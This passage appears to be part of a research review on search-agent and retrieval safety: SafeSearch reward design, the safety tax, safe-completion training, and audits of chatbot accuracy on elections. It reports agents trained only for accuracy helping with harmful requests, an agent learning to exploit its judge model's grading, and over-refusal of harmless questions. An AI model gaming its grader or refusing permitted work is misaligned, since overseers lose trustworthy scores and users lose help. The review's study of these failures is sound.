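| A 400-word summary | 38.9% |

Selecting passages hardly helped, presumably because it keeps the text closest to the harmful request. Summaries removed about a third of the increase, and most of that reduction came from two models, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama 3.1 8B.

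Blocking dangerous pages did not work well either. A LlamaGuard model flagged only 39 percent of the pages that provided everything the request asked for, and 19 percent of those that opposed the request. Stricter blocking would also remove warnings and reference material that people need. For example, if the hospital deleted its section on Sorvadine overdoses, the system would be less useful to a nurse treating one.

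Judging the request worked much better. The same LlamaGuard model flagged 97 percent of the harmful requests when given them alone, and 86 percent when given the page as well. It raised no false alarms on 488 trivia questions, but few of those are likely to contain alarming words, so this is weak evidence about over-refusal. The method fails if the person hides the purpose. When the researchers replaced the harmful requests with a neutral instruction to summarise the page, LlamaGuard flagged none of the instructions on their own, and 35 percent when given the pages as well.

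Phi-4 shows that a model can also use documents well for ordinary questions without using them as often to give harmful answers. It answered 92 percent of ordinary questions correctly with an oracle document and gave the harmful answer to 41 percent of the dangerous ones. Qwen2.5 7B did worse on both, answering 82 percent of ordinary questions correctly and giving the harmful answer to 83 percent of the dangerous ones. Across the five models in RAG-Safety-Bench, those that used documents best for ordinary questions tended to give fewer harmful answers (a correlation of −0.70), but five models are too few to establish a trend.

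## Can a model that searches be trained to be both accurate and safe?

Developers often train search agents with a reward only for correct answers. This can make an agent less safe, meaning more willing to help with harmful requests. Researchers have avoided this in a small agent by training it for accuracy and safety together. Its accuracy did not fall, but it declined harmless questions more often.

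### The cost of training for accuracy alone

In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues tested Qwen-2.5-7B alone and as a search agent with access to Wikipedia. They measured accuracy by exact match on trivia questions (TriviaQA) and multi-step questions (HotpotQA), and used an LLM judge to count harmful answers to the 313 requests in StrongREJECT. They trained the agent with the reinforcement learning algorithms GRPO, which Ground-GRPO and TruthRL also use, and PPO, which uses a second network to estimate an attempt's expected score.

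| System | TriviaQA, correct | HotpotQA, correct | StrongREJECT, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 39.2% | 19.7% | 14.3% |
| Search agent, untrained | 45.5% | 28.1% | 27.3% |
| Trained for accuracy only, PPO | 54.9% | 38.3% | 36.3% |
| Trained for accuracy only, GRPO | 54.7% | 39.7% | 20.0% |

After training with PPO, the agent was much more accurate than the model alone but gave harmful answers two and a half times as often. More than half of that increase came from running the model as a search agent, before any training. With GRPO, the agent was about as accurate as with PPO but gave fewer harmful answers than the untrained agent, perhaps because a stronger penalty kept it closer to the original model. Accuracy training therefore doesn't always make an agent more harmful. Searching doesn't always make a model more harmful either. When the larger Qwen-2.5-14B was run as an untrained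 search agent, the share of requests it answered harmfully fell from 8.8 to 7.9 percent, while its HotpotQA accuracy rose from 25.1 to 37.5 percent.

Ordinary refusal tests can miss some of the damage. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen and Llama models to search, again rewarding only correct answers and the right format. On a 100-point scale for refusing harmful requests, Qwen scored 91.8 before training and 92.5 after. In adversarial tests, however, the trained models wrote search queries that were much more harmful than those of the original models. Yang and colleagues explain that queries that closely follow a question's wording are good at finding its answer, so models rewarded for correct answers learn to follow the wording of harmful requests too. The original models more often searched for something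 safer, such as the legal consequences of a crime.

A direction in the models' internal activity corresponded to harmful queries. Penalising movement towards it during training restored the safety of the queries without lowering accuracy, and required no harmful requests in the training data.

### One reward for accuracy and one for safe help

Zhan and colleagues instead added harmful requests to the training data. They shuffled 79,168 ordinary questions together with 12,204 requests from WildTeaming, a collection of adversarial prompts that often use role play, so the agent trained on both kinds throughout.

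For an ordinary question, the agent earns 1 point if its answer matches the reference and nothing if it doesn't. For a harmful request, a judge model decides whether the answer is safe and rates the helpfulness of safe answers from 1 to 4. It also labels each search query safe or unsafe. Leaving aside a small penalty for bad formatting, the reward in the PPO version is

$$0.5\left(F + 0.01\sum_{t} 0.9^{\,t-1}\, v_t\right)$$

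where $F$ is the helpfulness rating of a safe answer, or −1.5 for an unsafe one, and $v_t$ is 1 if query number $t$ is safe and −3.5 if it is unsafe. If someone asks how much Sorvadine in a drink would make a person pass out, the rewards before counting queries are:

| Reply | Rating | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the amount | Unsafe | −0.75 |
| Only declines | 1 | 0.5 |
| Explains why drugging someone is dangerous | 2 | 1.0 |
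| Also offers a useful, safe alternative | 3 | 1.5 |

A safe first query adds only 0.005 points, and an unsafe one subtracts 0.0175. But the agent receives this reward at the query step, so training can credit or penalise the query directly.

The table shows results for the 7B model trained with PPO, including versions without one or both of the extra rewards. The last column gives results on OR-Bench, a set of harmless questions that look alarming.

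| Training | Harmful answers | Helpfulness of safe answers (1–4) | Harmful requests that led to a search | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 36.3% | 2.24 | 68.6% | 1.0% |
| SafeSearch | 0.2% | 2.65 | 4.9% | 12.1% |
| Without query reward | 5.8% | 2.36 | 27.9% | – |
| Without helpfulness rating | 1.6% | 1.70 | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| Without either | 0.2% | 1.61 | 1.4% | – |

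SafeSearch nearly eliminated harmful answers on StrongREJECT, and accuracy on TriviaQA stayed at 54.9 percent. Accuracy on HotpotQA was slightly higher than with accuracy-only training.

Removing the helpfulness rating made the agent less useful. All safe answers then received the same reward, so a flat refusal earned as much as a careful explanation. The agent also refused more than twice as many harmless questions.

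Removing the query reward raised the share of harmful answers from 0.2 to 5.8 percent, a surprisingly large effect for such a small reward. The increase is probably not due to chance, because every positive weight the researchers tried led to fewer harmful answers and more helpful ones than a weight of zero.

The agent became safer largely by not searching when it received a harmful request, so it had little chance to learn how to use dangerous pages safely. Not searching is reasonable when the request is plainly harmful, since AgentREVEAL found that requests are much easier to judge than pages. It may work less well when a person hides their purpose.

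The method worked much less well on a 3B model. Harmful answers fell from 63.5 to 15.0 percent on StrongREJECT, but only from 88.6 to 48.9 percent on WildTeaming's test prompts, even though the agent had trained on prompts of the same kind. The 7B model's rate on those prompts fell from 87.3 to 1.9 percent. Zhan and colleagues did not train a model larger than 7B, so it is unclear how much further the benefit grows with size.

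### Why blocking queries did so little

Filters would be simpler than retraining. The researchers tried two on the 7B agent trained only for accuracy. When the agent skipped every search whose query the judge labelled unsafe, harmful answers on StrongREJECT fell from 36.3 to 31.1 percent. Removing unsafe documents from the search results instead lowered the rate to 35.2 percent.

Harmful answers were most common when an agent had written an unsafe query, but blocking those queries did not remove most of the harm. This suggests that the queries were not its main cause. A model that is about to comply with a harmful request is also more likely to search for it. Without the search, the agent could still answer from stored knowledge or from harmless documents, as models did in the studies by An and colleagues and by Nawal and colleagues.

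Safety prompts and fetching the page before the request, which also leave the model's parameters alone, likewise helped only partly.

### How much of the improvement is real?

GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, graded the answers both during training and in the main tests. An agent can learn to exploit one judge's mistakes, which inflates its score from that judge. To check for this, Zhan and colleagues regraded the answers with Claude Sonnet 4. On 192 responses that people had labelled for safety, Claude's grades matched the labels 94.3 percent of the time and GPT-OSS-20B's matched 89.1 percent of the time.

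| Test and training | Harmful, GPT-OSS-20B as judge | Harmful, Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, accuracy only | 36.3% | 40.6% |
| StrongREJECT, SafeSearch | 0.2% | 5.9% |
| WildTeaming, accuracy only | 87.3% | 91.5% |
| WildTeaming, SafeSearch | 1.9% | 15.7% |

The improvement is still very large, but the rate is about 6 percent on plain requests and 16 percent on adversarial ones, rather than "almost none". Most of the gain in helpfulness disappears. With Claude as the judge, safe answers on StrongREJECT averaged 2.04 with both SafeSearch and accuracy-only training. The agent had probably learned to write safe answers that GPT-OSS-20B in particular rated highly.

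Over-refusal is the clearest remaining drawback. On 300 OR-Bench questions, the refusal rate was 5.4 percent for the untrained agent, 1.0 percent after accuracy-only training and 12.1 percent after SafeSearch. The accuracy tests could not detect this because they use trivia questions, which seldom sound dangerous.

Some of those refusals are debatable. In one case, someone asked which harmless compounds could imitate a dangerous reaction for a video. The agent declined but offered safe alternatives, and the grader counted the reply as a refusal. Zhan and colleagues argue that the reply was still useful. Counting only replies without useful content as refusals would lower the 12.1 percent, though they do not report by how much.

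SafeSearch also does not address unsupported answers. Its accuracy reward is the same exact-match rule that Jin and colleagues used, so it encourages guessing just as much. A reward for abstention like TruthRL's might help, but SafeSearch did not test one. It also used a simple word-matching retriever over a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which has fewer dangerous pages than the open web.

### The safety tax

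Zhan and colleagues mixed the two kinds of example because earlier work had found that adding safety training afterwards can damage a model's abilities. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, gave this loss its name. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines it for models that reason in writing. If $J$ is the model's reasoning performance, with parameters $\theta_0$ before safety training and $\theta$ after it, then

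$$\text{safety tax} = \max\left(0,\; J(\theta_0) - J(\theta)\right)$$

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, each for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. One version of the training data had the same short piece of reasoning before every refusal, while the other had long reasoning specific to each question. The table shows accuracy on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, and the share of 1,000 test requests that got harmful answers.

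| Safety training | s1.1: correct | Harmful | DeepSeek: correct | Harmful | LIMO: correct | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 60.4% | 55.6% | 50.7% | 49.5% | 29.5% |
| Short reasoning | 35.4% | 0.8% | 40.4% | 6.3% | 34.9% | 1.2% |
| Long reasoning | 51.5% | 30.8% | 54.6% | 42.1% | 41.4% | 30.5% |

Over three reasoning tests, s1.1's average accuracy fell from 63.4 to 32.5 percent with the short version and to 56.3 percent with the long one. The short version left it less accurate than the ordinary model from which it was made, which scored 40.8 percent. The fine-tuning probably taught s1.1 to stop reasoning early, since every example had the same short reasoning and none was a problem to solve. LIMO had the worst trade-off with the long version, losing 8 points of accuracy without becoming safer.

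The study shows that a crude second stage of training can badly damage a model's reasoning. It can't show that safety and reasoning conflict in general, and Huang and colleagues limit their conclusion to training in two separate stages. Their measure of harm was also broad, with a request for a Spanish swear word among the "harmful" questions.

Later methods try to protect reasoning during safety training. One, described in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. *SafeSearch* is evidence that mixed training can make a search model safer without reducing its accuracy, at least on trivia. But it doesn't include a version trained in two stages for comparison, so it can't show how much of the result is due to the mixing and how much to the rewards.

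### Grading the answer's content

SafeSearch took its helpfulness ratings from OpenAI's safe-completion training, which *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes. Older safety training taught models to answer a request fully if it was acceptable and refuse it otherwise. This works badly for dual-use requests, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. For example, OpenAI's o3 gave full technical details about igniting a firework material when the question sounded like an exercise, but refused to give them when the wording was more suspicious.

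Safe-completion training grades what the answer contains. The model first learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, a general answer without dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

$$r = h \cdot s$$

where $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is compliance with the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. Suppose someone asks what happens if a person takes Sorvadine with alcohol. With invented scores, the rewards might be:

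| Answer | $h$ | $s$ | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the amounts that cause unconsciousness | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Only declines | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Warns of the danger and lists the symptoms that need a doctor | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |

A dangerous answer receives no reward, however helpful it is, and a flat refusal receives little, so the best strategy is to give as much help as the policy allows.

Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models, one with refusal training and one with safe-completion training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. People rated pairs of responses to 2,000 ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy:

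| Model | Responses rated safe | Judged more helpful than its counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Matched model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Matched model, safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The matched pair is the better evidence, and it shows a gain mostly in helpfulness. In tests with about 9,000 prompts and automatic graders, safe-completion training made the matched model safer on dual-use requests and left it about as safe on openly malicious ones, though slightly worse on those involving illicit behaviour.

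When the models did give unsafe answers, those answers were less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 14.7 percent of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's.

The helpfulness of safe answers to malicious requests rose by more than a point on the four-point scale. Much of this gain could come from better refusals, since a flat refusal scores 1 and an answer with only safety advice scores 2.

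An outside test, *DUAL-Bench* (2025), was less favourable. It tested models that read both images and text, and found that the GPT-5 family had the highest rate of safe completion, at an average of only 7.9 percent. GPT-5's training may have carried over poorly to images, or the benchmark may have a stricter standard for safe completion.

### Where the trade-off remains

OpenAI's later models did not improve steadily. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives scores on difficult conversations for five generations, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6. The share of acceptable responses about violent crime fell from 95.5 to 93.4 percent, with a peak of 97.5 in between. For hateful content it rose from 80.8 to 98.2 percent, and for gore it fell from 80.0 to 70.8 percent.

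GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that it handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and is also more helpful with legitimate ones. The published figures for biology show both errors falling over two generations, but not at every step:

| Biology requests | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
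| Severe risk, handled safely | 95.8% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Dual-use, handled safely | 92.6% | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Harmless, not over-refused | 91.7% | 98.9% | 97.8% |

GPT-5.6 refused far fewer harmless questions than GPT-5.5 but was slightly less safe. Astra was much safer than GPT-5.6 and refused slightly more harmless questions. Astra still did better than GPT-5.5 on all three measures, so safety improved overall without an increase in refusals of harmless questions.

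The outside organisation SecureBio found a similar trade-off when it tested Astra with its additional safeguards. The system refused 82.9 percent of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it allowed 95.3 percent of the harmless ones, down from 99 percent. OpenAI also warns that some of the high safety scores of GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, may reflect a general tendency to refuse.

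None of these figures isolates the effect of searching. The best recent evidence on that effect is Reflection AI's test of Beam, in which search tools lowered the rate of safe responses only slightly.

The conflict between accuracy and safety in the *SafeSearch* experiments came mostly from rewarding the agent only for accuracy, which did not train it to treat trivia questions and requests for help with crimes differently. Answering trivia correctly does not require helping with crimes. The two kinds of request are easy to tell apart, and a model can learn to search only when asked the trivia questions.

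The trade-off remains when an honest person and a dangerous one need the same information. A nurse and a poisoner could use the same words to ask which dose of Sorvadine causes unconsciousness. A general answer reduces the risk but may be too vague for the nurse. No reward based on the text alone can achieve both accuracy and safety in this case, so developers need to know who is asking. OpenAI gives vetted organisations access to biological answers that it withholds from the public. A hospital could similarly reserve its overdose data for staff who have signed in.

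## How reliable are the answer engines that people use?

Most of the experiments described so far fixed the model, the instructions and the documents in advance. ChatGPT and Google are products that combine a model with live web search, hidden instructions and filters, and the companies that run them can change them at any time. Journalists, charities and researchers audit these products from outside by asking questions and grading the answers.

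"Safety" here means avoiding false or unsupported claims. These audits measure the harm a misleading answer could cause, such as making someone miss a voting deadline, rather than whether a model helps with dangerous requests.

Published error rates for answer engines depend heavily on what counts as an error. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Experts judged over 12,500 responses, according to Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact check*, whose author is one of those experts. On elections, 90 percent of the answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only about 36 percent contained a factual error. More than half of the election answers therefore failed only on bias or choice of sources.

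### Identifying news articles

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested eight AI search tools in early 2025, including ChatGPT Search, Gemini, Copilot and two versions each of Perplexity and Grok. The researchers took excerpts from 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers (Columbia Journalism Review, *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*). They gave each excerpt to every tool and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries.

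The test used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search listed the original article among its first three results. Some of the publishers blocked AI companies' crawlers, and a tool that could not read an article should have declined to answer. The tools were generally bad at declining and gave wrong or speculative answers instead. They also made up links and cited copies of articles on other sites, even when the publisher had a licensing deal with the company behind the tool.

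The paid tools gave more answers that were confident but wrong than the free ones did. One possible reason is that they attempted more of the questions, as a model does when its training rewards only correct answers.

All these products have since changed, and few people use a chatbot to trace an excerpt. A later study in 2025 by the BBC and other public broadcasters was closer to ordinary use, because its questions to chatbots were about the content of news stories. About 45 percent of the responses contained errors, according to TechSpot's *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong*.

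### The same question every day

Those studies can't show whether a chatbot's errors persist from one day to the next. In 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began asking leading chatbots the same questions every day as a benchmark. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers the first ten weeks and 22 questions, some simple and others on contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. People graded the answers on five criteria: factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency, and civic responsibility, which includes balance.

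Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claim behind any of the more sensitive civic questions. The "confidence problem" in the report's subtitle was mostly that chatbots failed to signal doubt. They sometimes presented an old figure or policy as current, and several presented a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations. The report's title describes an exception, since answers were clearly inconsistent in only a handful of cases, although one model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

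Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate a general error rate, but asking them every day can expose errors that a single test would miss. Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong answer to a question on one day in ten, at random. A researcher who asks once has a 90 percent chance of seeing no error, while one who asks every day for ten weeks will see about seven errors.

*How AIs responded to the 2024 U.S. presidential election* (Zhao, 2025) describes a project that asked 12 models more than 12,000 questions during the campaign and collected over 16 million responses. The models' answers shifted noticeably with software updates and election events.

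### Voting rules

Questions about how to vote suit an audit well, because official answers exist and a wrong answer can cost someone their vote. In June 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) tested the default free models of six companies, with web search enabled. de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, report the results for ten states. Before grading, the researchers wrote a full answer to each question from official sources. An LLM then flagged possible errors, and seven analysts assigned the grades:

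| Grade | Meaning | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and complete | Current, specific and clear | 71% | 55% |
| Incomplete or unclear | Correct at its core, but a voter who followed it could still fail | 16% | about 27% |
| Outdated or inaccurate | Gives old rules as current, or contradicts official sources | 12% | 18% |

GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89 percent of the English questions and Gemini 3.5 Flash to 84 percent. The other four models (Grok 4.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark) scored between 61 and 66 percent. All six did worse in Spanish, and Muse Spark fell to 38 percent. The scores dropped mainly because the models left out more conditions and exceptions.

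De la Fuente and colleagues conclude that 12 percent of the English answers could seriously mislead a voter. That looks too low, because they define an incomplete answer as one that could lead to a rejected ballot or a missed deadline. Some of the omissions they describe are less serious, so the true figure is probably between 12 and 29 percent.

In October, shortly before the midterm elections, the company Dewey Digital conducted a second audit for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. It tested ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search with questions taken word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Gardner reports the results for a sample of the answers in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. Of the answers about the practical details of voting, 13.9 percent stated a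 wrong or outdated fact, but only 5.9 percent could mislead a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step.

Gardner reports that about a third of Claude's answers on voting were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If each product supplied the same number of answers, about 7 percent of the other four products' answers were wrong or outdated.

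The three election studies of 2026 produced six different failure rates:

| Results from | Date | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Government (Forum AI's study) | Published May | Inaccuracy, bias or poor sources | 90% |
| | | At least one factual error | about 36% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues, English only | June | Incomplete, outdated or inaccurate | 29% |
| | | Outdated or inaccurate | 12% |
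| Gardner, voting logistics | October | Outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact | 13.9% |
| | | Could mislead a voter | 5.9% |

The 12 and 13.9 percent figures may be close by coincidence, even though their definitions are similar. ISD chose states with complicated or recently changed rules, which should raise the error rate. The October audit used the questions people most often type into Google and tested different versions of the products.

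These figures also don't show that chatbots have improved since the previous presidential election, although they probably have. In a 2024 test of five models, including GPT-4 and Claude, half of the responses were inaccurate and more than a third were incomplete or harmful, according to Northeastern University's *How AI chatbots could improve civic engagement in the 2024 election*. That test used different questions and graders, so the results aren't directly comparable.

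### Answers that never came

An audit that grades only the answers a chatbot gives can make one that often declines look accurate. Before the British election of July 2024, the Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* compared three chatbots on 100 questions. ChatGPT-4o generally answered, while Gemini often declined. Comparing their error rates would be unfair to ChatGPT if Gemini had skipped the harder questions. It would also overlook any easy questions that Gemini failed to answer for its users.

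Non-answers were also common in October 2026. Gardner reports that 14 percent of English responses and 32 percent of Spanish responses to the same voting questions were "a refusal, an error or no answer". This category combines abstention, policy refusal and technical failure. Better sources would help if the products abstained because they found few reliable pages in Spanish, but the companies would need to repair the software if the failures were technical.

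### Rules with exceptions

Many errors in the ISD study came from leaving out a rule's conditions or missing a recent change to it. In Pennsylvania, for example, a court ruled in 2025 that election officials may not reject a mail ballot just because the voter wrote the wrong date on the envelope. All six models still told voters, in English, Spanish or both, that a wrong date could get their ballot rejected.

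The consumer organisation Which? found similar errors on travellers' legal rights. Copilot wrongly said that passengers are always entitled to a full refund when a flight is cancelled or delayed. ChatGPT said that travel insurance is mandatory for visits to the Schengen area, the group of European countries without border checks between them. The law does not require it for people who travel without a visa.

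This kind of error could be especially dangerous in medicine, for example if an answer about Sorvadine leaves out the lower limit for people with kidney disease. An audit that checks only stated facts would pass that answer, while ISD's grading would mark it as incomplete. To measure the danger, an auditor would also have to judge what could happen to a patient whose nurse followed the answer, much as the October audit separated wrong answers from those that could make someone lose their vote.

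### Questions that contain a false claim

Chatbots did better when the user's question contained a well-known falsehood. ISD asked six models leading questions about disputed election claims. The models refuted the claim in 91 percent of the English responses and affirmed it in 4 of 300. An LLM graded the responses, and analysts checked 5 percent of the grades by hand.

Those claims were probably easier to refute because they were well known. The models did best on past allegations of fraud, which fact-checkers had covered extensively, and worse on vaguer concerns. Five of the six models failed, in at least one language, to refute a claim about ballot harvesting (collecting other people's ballots) in North Carolina.

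NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that chatbots debunked the false narratives only about three quarters of the time. A digital literacy expert quoted there said, however, that a teacher would be "ecstatic" if students did as well with a search engine. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) cites figures from NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources. The ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in response to 35 percent of NewsGuard's news prompts in August 2025, up from 18 percent a year earlier.

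### Live sources

Laboratory tests usually supply a fixed set of documents, while public products search a web that contains mistakes, old pages and text written by other AI systems. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), *The Washington Post* had six chatbots make more than 3,000 guides in all, for addresses in every US county. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that was not taking place, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. The errors often came from inaccurate websites that appeared to have been written with AI. An answer based on such a site may be fully supported by its citation and still be false, like the answer that repeats a misprint in the Sorvadine leaflet.

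Chatbots can give false answers even when a correct page is available on the web. In August 2026, Full Fact (2026) reported that several chatbots gave false answers about fake images and untrue stories both before and after the charity published its checks of them.

In the ISD study, neither the number of citations nor their type predicted accuracy. GPT-5.5 gave 867 citations in its answers about voting, 95 percent of them to government sites. Gemini gave 2,648, only 38 percent of them to government sites, and was nearly as accurate. But answers without any citation were much worse. Only a third were complete, and fewer than one in ten were complete in Spanish. De la Fuente and colleagues think the models probably answered those questions from stored knowledge without searching. That would explain many outdated answers, though the models may also have skipped the search more often on certain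 kinds of question.

### Product settings

Audits also test features that a laboratory study of the same model would leave out, such as partnerships with information providers. Before the 2026 US midterms, OpenAI and Anthropic both arranged to use voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works, and Anthropic also planned to show users banners (Tech Policy Press, *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*). Schaul and Duncan found that these partnerships did not prevent significant errors.

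Auditors can assess a product's safeguards only if they use it as the public does. Developer interfaces, which let software send thousands of questions automatically, may lack the instructions, filters and election safeguards of the consumer versions. ISD used these interfaces for five of the six models it tested, and its researchers warn that voters may see different answers. An auditor could measure the difference by asking both versions the same questions several times on the same day, then publish both error rates.

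Audits cannot show how often people meet these errors, even when they test an exact copy of the public product, because auditors choose the questions. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyses 250,000 conversations from one week and finds that about 0.51 percent of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting. An error rate of one in three on voting questions is therefore weak evidence about Claude's answers in general, though it matters a great deal to the people who ask those questions.

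### Which part failed?

A wrong answer from a public product can result from a bad source, a failed search or a model that misused a good page. An auditor usually sees only the answer and its links, but comparing products can help identify the cause. In Arizona, voters in 2026 had five calendar days after the election to fix a signature problem on a mail ballot, but five of the six models in ISD's test gave the older deadline of five business days. When nearly every product makes the same mistake, the likely cause is that the current rule is hard to find online. In Ohio, accuracy ranged from 30 to 83 percent across the models, so the models or their search systems probably differed in ability.

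Answer engines may explain a rule when asked about it directly but omit it when asked a broader question. In Utah, a mail ballot without the required four identification digits can still count if the voter's signature matches. When ISD asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 responses explained the exception, but 4 of 36 responses to three broader questions about voting by mail did. The direct question may have led to a better search, or the models may have had the same pages both times and left the exception out of the broader answers.

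Researchers can separate these explanations by controlling what the model reads. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* gave models summaries of relevant articles from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The best system's F1 score, averaged over the possible verdicts, rose from 0.27 to 0.90. The researchers concluded that the models were limited mainly by access to the right information, not by reasoning. That may be true of fact-checking, where a summary of a fact-check probably contains the verdict. It is less true of charts and tables, where even the best model in *VELD-QA* made errors when given exactly the right pages.
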